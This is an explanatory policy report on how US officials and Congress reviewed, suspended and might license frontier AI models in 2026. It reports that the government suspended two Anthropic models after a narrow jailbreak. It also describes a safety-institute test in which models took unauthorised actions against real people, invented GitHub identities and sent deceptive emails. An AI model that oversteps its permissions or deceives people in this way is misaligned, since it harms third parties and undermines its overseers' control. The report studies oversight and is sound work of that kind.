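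At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Presumably it couldn't tell which of its users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

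The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In a demonstration the company had seen, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

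Anthropic also pointed out that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. The British institute had found a jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, which supports that argument.

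This is mostly one side's account, and officials may have known more than they told Anthropic. But export control was a poor fit for the danger as Anthropic understood it. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using the model.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations first, with the government's approval, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days. Anthropic had obeyed the directive while disputing it. In its statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

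### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reports that the government wanted to test the security of new models before wider release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

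OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's shutdown, and said it was limiting the preview at the government's request, Fortune (2026) reports. Altman told his staff in a memo that this was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly, but added that "this is not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration lifted the limits in early July. A White House official then denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had not needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

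That denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. If officials approved each customer, a company they turned down could not use the model during the preview, whatever anyone called the decision. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have refused. It had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, which suggests it cooperated willingly. But by the time it launched the preview, it had seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market in one evening. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

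The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, called the pattern the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, without explicit authority from Congress. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also called it a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

### A framework the public can't read

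The White House said it had completed its AI framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It briefed a wider group of companies on 4 August but did not publish the text. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

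Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials told companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers therefore get roughly the version customers will use, but too late to prevent harm during internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

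One reported provision would restrict internal use during the review. The developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. If officials applied this strictly, a company that volunteered would lose much of the use of its best model for up to 30 days, while a competitor that didn't volunteer would face no such limits. That would be a strong reason not to volunteer, and only a compulsory rule could put both companies in the same position.

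The framework leaves out models with published weights, although officials told companies they were considering including such models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their weights. Nolan reports that some American companies that publish weights worry that customers will prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved".

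The White House faced pressure to publish the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned". On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic unsettled matters, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious loss, because Britain's institute has been one of the most productive testers of American models.

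### What the informal process lacked

Without published criteria, nobody outside government could tell why Fable 5 went offline for everyone while GPT-5.6 launched with 20 customers. The models may have posed different risks, or officials may have trusted OpenAI more. De Mooy writes that by early August about 100 organisations were approved to use restricted models, but the government had not published the rules for choosing them. A university or small security company that wanted access had no way to show that it qualified.

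The companies also had no reliable timetable. Anthropic's customers had no warning of the shutdown and no date for the models' return, so a hospital that had built Fable 5 into its records system couldn't tell whether to wait a week or switch suppliers. OpenAI hoped for a broad release within weeks but could not promise a date. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for officials to answer a developer who asks whether a model is covered.

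Written reasons would have helped the government as well as Anthropic. CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* reports that the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and that the two were in court over the decision. Nothing in the published record shows that the June directive was punishment, but some people will suspect it was, and a short unclassified explanation would have given the government a way to answer them.

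Developers also had no one to appeal to within the process. CNN reports that companies didn't have a single official to contact. Wilson Sonsini warns that companies have little ability to challenge a decision that their model is covered, because the evidence is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision. Anthropic might have challenged the export directive in court, but a national security case would probably have lasted longer than nineteen days. OpenAI had even less to challenge, since the White House maintained that it had made no decision.

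The government has a reasonable case for acting quickly and keeping some things secret. If a jailbreak did let criminals attack hospitals, a month of hearings would be far too slow, whereas the Commerce Department's directive took effect the same evening. A published threshold for hacking ability might show other countries what American agencies can measure, and developers could game it more easily. Companies would also be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if a public report might describe how it works.

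These arguments justify secrecy about test methods and results much better than secrecy about procedure. An adversary learns nothing useful from knowing that a review lasts at most 30 days or that a rejected customer can ask for a second decision. De Mooy points out that for decades the government has published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that every review end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons redacted only where national security requires it. In an emergency, officials could cut off access first and give their reasons within a few days.

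De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Without them, nobody can say whether the reviews work. The government's own AI testing centre isn't filling the gap, because it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had both come through the June restrictions, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Nolan reports that the models invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same versions. But the models misbehaved without a jailbreak, so a review that looked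 only at jailbreaks would have missed the problem.

### The White House Accord

In September, after President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, the White House invited technology executives to lunch. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX.

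The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and conduct during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
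3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The agreement has no legal force, though the signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

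The third layer was a real change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some officials were also suspicious of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development.

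The June order and the September accord cover different parts of the problem.

| | Executive Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Federal officials | Company staff and an outside auditor |
| What they check | A new model, especially its hacking ability | Whether the company's safety controls work |
| When | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During training and deployment |
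| Who receives the findings | The government | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None |

The Accord applies earlier than the order, during training, and also covers biological and chemical dangers. But its auditors, much like those in Illinois, check the controls and may never test the model themselves. Nothing in the four layers delays a release. If an auditor reported in November that a company's monitoring had failed, the board committee would have to make sure staff fixed it, but the company could launch its next model in the meantime.

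The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A statute could protect the companies from such claims, which gives them a reason to want one.

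### The first deadlines

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set dates. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold its board committee's first meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

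Anthropic and OpenAI have a head start because they had already brought in outside evaluators. It is unclear whether those evaluators count as auditors under the Accord. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, for example, lasts only four months, whereas the third layer seems to call for a continuing check. OpenAI took about two months to go from Altman's promise of embedded evaluators to signed agreements. A company that began its search after the December meeting would have four weeks.

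The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could spend January helping to write those standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

By early December, the Accord had produced commitments and dates but no published audit. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, which Trump announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is due around 1 February 2027, about a day after the companies' deadline for minimum standards, so the Force will have almost no evidence on whether the audits work.

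## Who may block a release, and for how long

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the White House Accord lets an official stop a release, but the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in one evening using a law written for exports. In August, five Democratic senators called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statutory framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may switch to Chinese models.

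Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make developers hand over a model before release, and others would let the government stop a dangerous model at any time.

### Review before release

The American AI Security Act is the only one of these bills that comes close to requiring approval for a release, because the NSA's recommendations would work much like orders. The agency would review a model again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk lists the dangers that reviewers would look for but does not give the level of danger a model must reach before the agency can demand changes. The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence in November.

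The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill, contains no pass mark, deadline or appeal process. A developer that took part in the Department of Energy's tests could release its model however bad the results were.

The bill doesn't define when a developer has finished taking part in testing. If the department wanted to keep testing until September and the developer launched in April, the developer might be breaking the law. The fine is at least $1 million a day, so five months would cost at least $150 million. The missing deadline could give the department an informal veto. By June 2026 the Senate had taken no action on the bill since referring it to committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders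 for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a lighter requirement in July. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency would offer security advice that the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't cover tests that take longer than 21 days, or disagreements about their results.

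A developer that skipped the review would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before the attorney general could act. After that, the fine would be at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. That is about 0.2% of a $20 billion annual revenue, so a court would have to set the fine well above the minimum to deter a large developer.

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a related bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board and lengthened the access period to 45 days. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

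### Emergency power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An order could cover development, internal use or release, and could apply to only some customers or uses. For example, the secretary could block a model's hacking tools without shutting down a hospital's records system that runs on the same model.

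The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making new findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. A company that broke an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

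The word "imminent" is less restrictive in this bill than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A model could carry a material risk today even if the disaster would be two years away. A secretary cautious about blocking a release might wait for signs of an attack, while another might act on test results alone.

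The power doesn't cover smaller harms. For example, the secretary couldn't use it against a model likely to help criminals steal $300 million. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident developers must report involve no harm, so officials would learn about many incidents but could act only on very large ones.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with much the same threshold, but the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for a suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Outside evaluators who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic would be subject to this law and had lost two models to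 a government order in June, so it had good reason to want both court approval and a high threshold.

Cruz has been negotiating a Senate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The government could also block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

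On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bipartisan Senate bill might appear the following week. The three senators disagreed about who should run the tests, and they had not published the bill's text by 14 September.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing*. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown.

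| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | Time limit | If time runs out | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | No standard reported | 30 days, plus up to 30 | Developer may release | None reported |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developer, after taking part in tests | Nothing | None | No rule | None specified |
| Warner's July bill | Developer, after giving access | Nothing | 21 days | Developer may release | Only over whether the model must register |
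| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Order lapses | Department hearing, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None reported | No block without a judge's order | A court decides from the start |
| Senate talks | Government, details unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Federal court |

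### When the reviewer is late

The American AI Security Act defaults to release, so a developer can go ahead if the government misses its deadline. Under a default to hold, the developer would have to wait for the review to finish. An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, would have set up a review office with 50 technical experts. It also leaned towards release, with a presumption of approval that the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised as friendly to business.

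The choice between releasing and holding models by default while their reviews are unfinished matters most when reviewers are overloaded. Suppose the NSA can finish 20 reviews a year and developers submit 30 models. If the default is release, ten models a year go on sale without a finished review. If the default is to hold them, the queue grows by ten models a year, so after two years it is 20 models long and a new model waits a year for its turn.

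A developer has less reason to answer reviewers' questions quickly if it expects approval automatically when the deadline passes, and an agency has less reason to hurry if it can hold a model indefinitely. Starting the clock only once testers have everything they need deals with the first problem, and more money for reviewers helps with the second. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, in return for target dates for reviews.

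Under US drug law, a company can begin a human trial 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however late the decision is. The difference makes sense because an early trial exposes perhaps 50 people, while sales may expose millions.

AI law could copy this by letting a developer release a model to selected partners if the reviewer is late, but not publish its weights. General access through the company's own servers falls between the two. With the earlier illustrative figures, waiting another month is worthwhile if the chance of a major harm is above about 4%. Reviewers could run a quick set of tests in the first ten days and hold only the models whose risk appears to be above that level.

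### One borderline model under three proposals

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to sell it from 1 April. On 20 March, testers find that it can break into well-defended company networks once someone gets past its safeguards, which their experts did in six hours. Government analysts estimate a 5% chance that criminals will use it to cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single attack within a year, while the developer puts the chance at 0.1%.

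Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA has had the model since 1 March. On 31 March it extends its review, so the developer can't launch on 1 April as planned. On 25 April it recommends stronger safeguards and limiting the hacking tools to vetted customers. The developer needs two weeks to make the changes and launches on 9 May, 38 days late. If the NSA had sent nothing by 30 April, the developer could have launched the model unchanged.

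Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the developer's licensed verifier makes the discovery and decides that the risk is imminent. It must tell the commerce secretary by 23 March. The secretary hears the developer's objections and serves a provisional order on 31 March. If the developer makes the required changes by 14 April and applies to have the order lifted, the secretary must answer by 28 April.

If the developer contests the provisional order instead, it has until 10 April to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide by 10 May. A final order on 12 May would keep the model off sale until 10 August, and the secretary could then renew it. But if the secretary issued no final order by 15 May, the provisional order would lapse and the developer could launch. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

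Under **Anthropic's draft**, an outside evaluator also reports the danger by 23 March, and the Commerce Department then goes to court. If the ordinary court rules apply, a judge could block the launch within a day or two. An emergency order that a judge grants without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. After that, the judge has to hold a hearing. If the judge turns the department down, the model goes on sale on 1 April.

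The judge's decision may depend on exactly what the department has to prove. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than false. A 5% estimate would not prove that a catastrophe will happen, but it might be enough to prove that the model carries a serious risk of one. The FRONTIER Act's wording suggests that the department has to prove the risk. A statute should state this explicitly, because serious AI risks will often have a low probability but would cause great harm.

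The result also depends on a damage estimate that nobody can make precisely. If the analysts had expected at most $600 million of damage and no mass casualties, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have given the government no power to stop the launch. The NSA could still have delayed it until 9 May.

### What needs a statute

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and Congress has not given any of them a general power to approve AI models. The Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make certain decisions of great economic and political importance. A president who tried to create a licensing system under an old law would probably lose in court.

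On 1 March 2024, without passing a law, India's government told online platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The technology ministry's advisory came shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot angered officials with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The advisory didn't explain what standard a model had to meet or how long a decision would take. Start-up founders and investors objected, and a minister said the rule was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

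The FRONTIER Act would make its new emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The limit would not cover other reasons, so officials who cited a smaller danger, such as the apparently minor flaws behind the Fable 5 shutdown, might still be able to use export controls without the bill's deadlines or hearing. Anthropic's draft would close that gap by barring other agencies from suspending a model at all.

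### Free speech and access to a judge

American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Developers could argue that a model's weights or answers are speech and that a release veto is censorship.

Courts have accepted part of this argument. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that principle but upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the software did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

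A law that blocks a model because it can break into computer networks would have a reasonable chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, but blocking one because officials dislike its answers on history would be much harder to defend. Publishing a model's weights looks more like speech than selling access to it does, although few people could get any meaning from reading the weights.

If judges treat a release as speech, the time limits will matter a great deal. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof, any restraint before a court decision to be brief, and the court to decide promptly. A 60-day review with no clear route to a judge would fit these conditions badly. A developer could probably sue the NSA under the general law on agency decisions, but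 the case would rarely finish before the review did.

The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to show the developer all the information behind an order, with no stated exception for classified evidence. But the department that issued the order also holds the hearing, and courts can't review a provisional order during the 45 days it lasts unless the developer challenges the law itself as unconstitutional. Congress could fix this by letting a judge examine a provisional order within ten days.

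A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. The judge would ask whether the secretary's decision was reasonable and lawful, without reassessing how dangerous the model was. In the example, a secretary who explained the 5% estimate carefully would probably win even if the judge found 1% more convincing.

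Court orders also have practical limits. In 1979 a US federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against releasing a model's weights would likewise be much less useful if a foreign developer published equally capable ones.

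### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act's preemption provision bars states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, incident reports and outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the provision's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

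The ban on state duties would take effect on enactment, but the federal duties would phase in. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a safety framework, and the first reports from licensed verifiers would come later. California might therefore be unable to enforce SB 53 for months before the federal replacement began. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule takes effect.

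The bill would stop states from requiring outside approval, on catastrophic-risk grounds, before a model is released. But it doesn't clearly cover a state order to shut down a dangerous model, and the limit on other emergency powers applies only to federal officials. The shutdown powers that California governor-elect Becerra wants might survive, though a court could find that they conflict with federal law.

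Preemption has divided Congress several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' plan would also override some state laws.

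Permanently banning state audits is a large concession in return for a federal power that officials may never use. The trade would be more reasonable if the federal law also guaranteed testing before release, or if preemption expired after a few years so that Congress had to review the results.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

The current Congress has little time left to pass the FRONTIER Act. Saxena reported that in September Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who leads the bill with Trahan, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At that time, LegiScan listed no action on the bill since the House referred it to committee in July.

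In the next Congress, the 56 Democratic senators will need at least four Republicans to pass an AI bill, because ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Congress hasn't settled who would write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from their own committees, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the Senate Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't stated a view. The American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act each went to two House committees in 2026, and a special committee could consider them together.

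Companies have also proposed an industry-run regulator as an alternative to a government veto. It would be modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. King & Spalding reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the idea with the industry. FINRA can expel a firm from the business, so a body with similar powers could block a release. But the government's Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, and an AI version would need a public supervisor with comparable expertise.

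An emergency power to stop a model is the federal proposal most likely to become law. It appears in the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks, and leading members of both parties have worked on it. The most likely obstacle is federal preemption of state laws. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments in November, so they have more state laws to protect. But those gains may also lead to more state AI rules, which would give AI companies and their Republican allies a stronger reason to accept federal powers in exchange for one national standard.

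Review before release will probably move more slowly. Gottheimer wants to begin with national security and critical infrastructure, and said in November that success would mean a good bill that can pass the House and then the Senate. Under his American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to write rules on which models are covered before the NSA could review any. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power needs no such rules, so the commerce secretary could use it from the day the bill became law.
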